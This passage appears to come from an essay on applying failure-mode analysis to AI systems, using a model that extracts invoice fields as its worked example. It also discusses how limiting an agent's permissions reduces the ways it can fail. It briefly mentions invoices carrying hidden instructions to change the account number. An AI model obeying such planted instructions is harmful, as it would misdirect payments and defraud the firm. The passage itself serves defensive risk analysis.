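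None of these studies compares the failures found by an analysis with those found by ordinary testing of the same system. A developer could do this by having one team complete the analysis before release while another runs the usual tests, then checking both teams' lists of failures against a year of incidents. The study of two English hospital teams similarly compared the teams' analyses with incident reports.

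### Can anyone analyse a general-purpose model?

The participants in the 2022 interviews questioned how either method could work for a model with no defined application, or with many. A general-purpose language model can read invoices, write software and discuss an illness. A complete list of its possible failures would have to cover every task under every condition, and users keep finding new tasks. Even a very long list would give people a false sense of security if they thought it was complete.

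The objection is right about the model but is weaker for a particular use of it. If the firm uses a general-purpose model only to extract the supplier, amount, date and account number from an invoice, each of the four can be wrong, missing or late, which gives twelve failure modes that a team can list without understanding the model. The team can't list every cause, since an invoice may be handwritten or stained, or may contain hidden instructions to change the account number. But some controls don't depend on the cause. Requiring a person to approve any payment above $5,000, or any new account number, limits the damage from a misreading that nobody anticipated.

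This works only while the model and its use stay the same. If staff start giving the model contracts to read, the twelve rows no longer cover what it does. If the supplier replaces the model with a newer version, the old occurrence ratings may be wrong even for typed invoices. Pan and colleagues therefore require developers to record every change to a model, prompt or tool and to retest whatever it affects.

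An agent's permissions strongly affect how many failure modes the analysis must list. An agent that can only queue payments for approval can fail in far fewer ways than one that can also send email, edit supplier records and transfer money. A firm can therefore make the analysis easier by giving its agent less access. The developer of a public chatbot has no equivalent way to limit what people ask. It can analyse particular uses, such as conversations with someone in crisis, but some of the uses it leaves out may also be dangerous.
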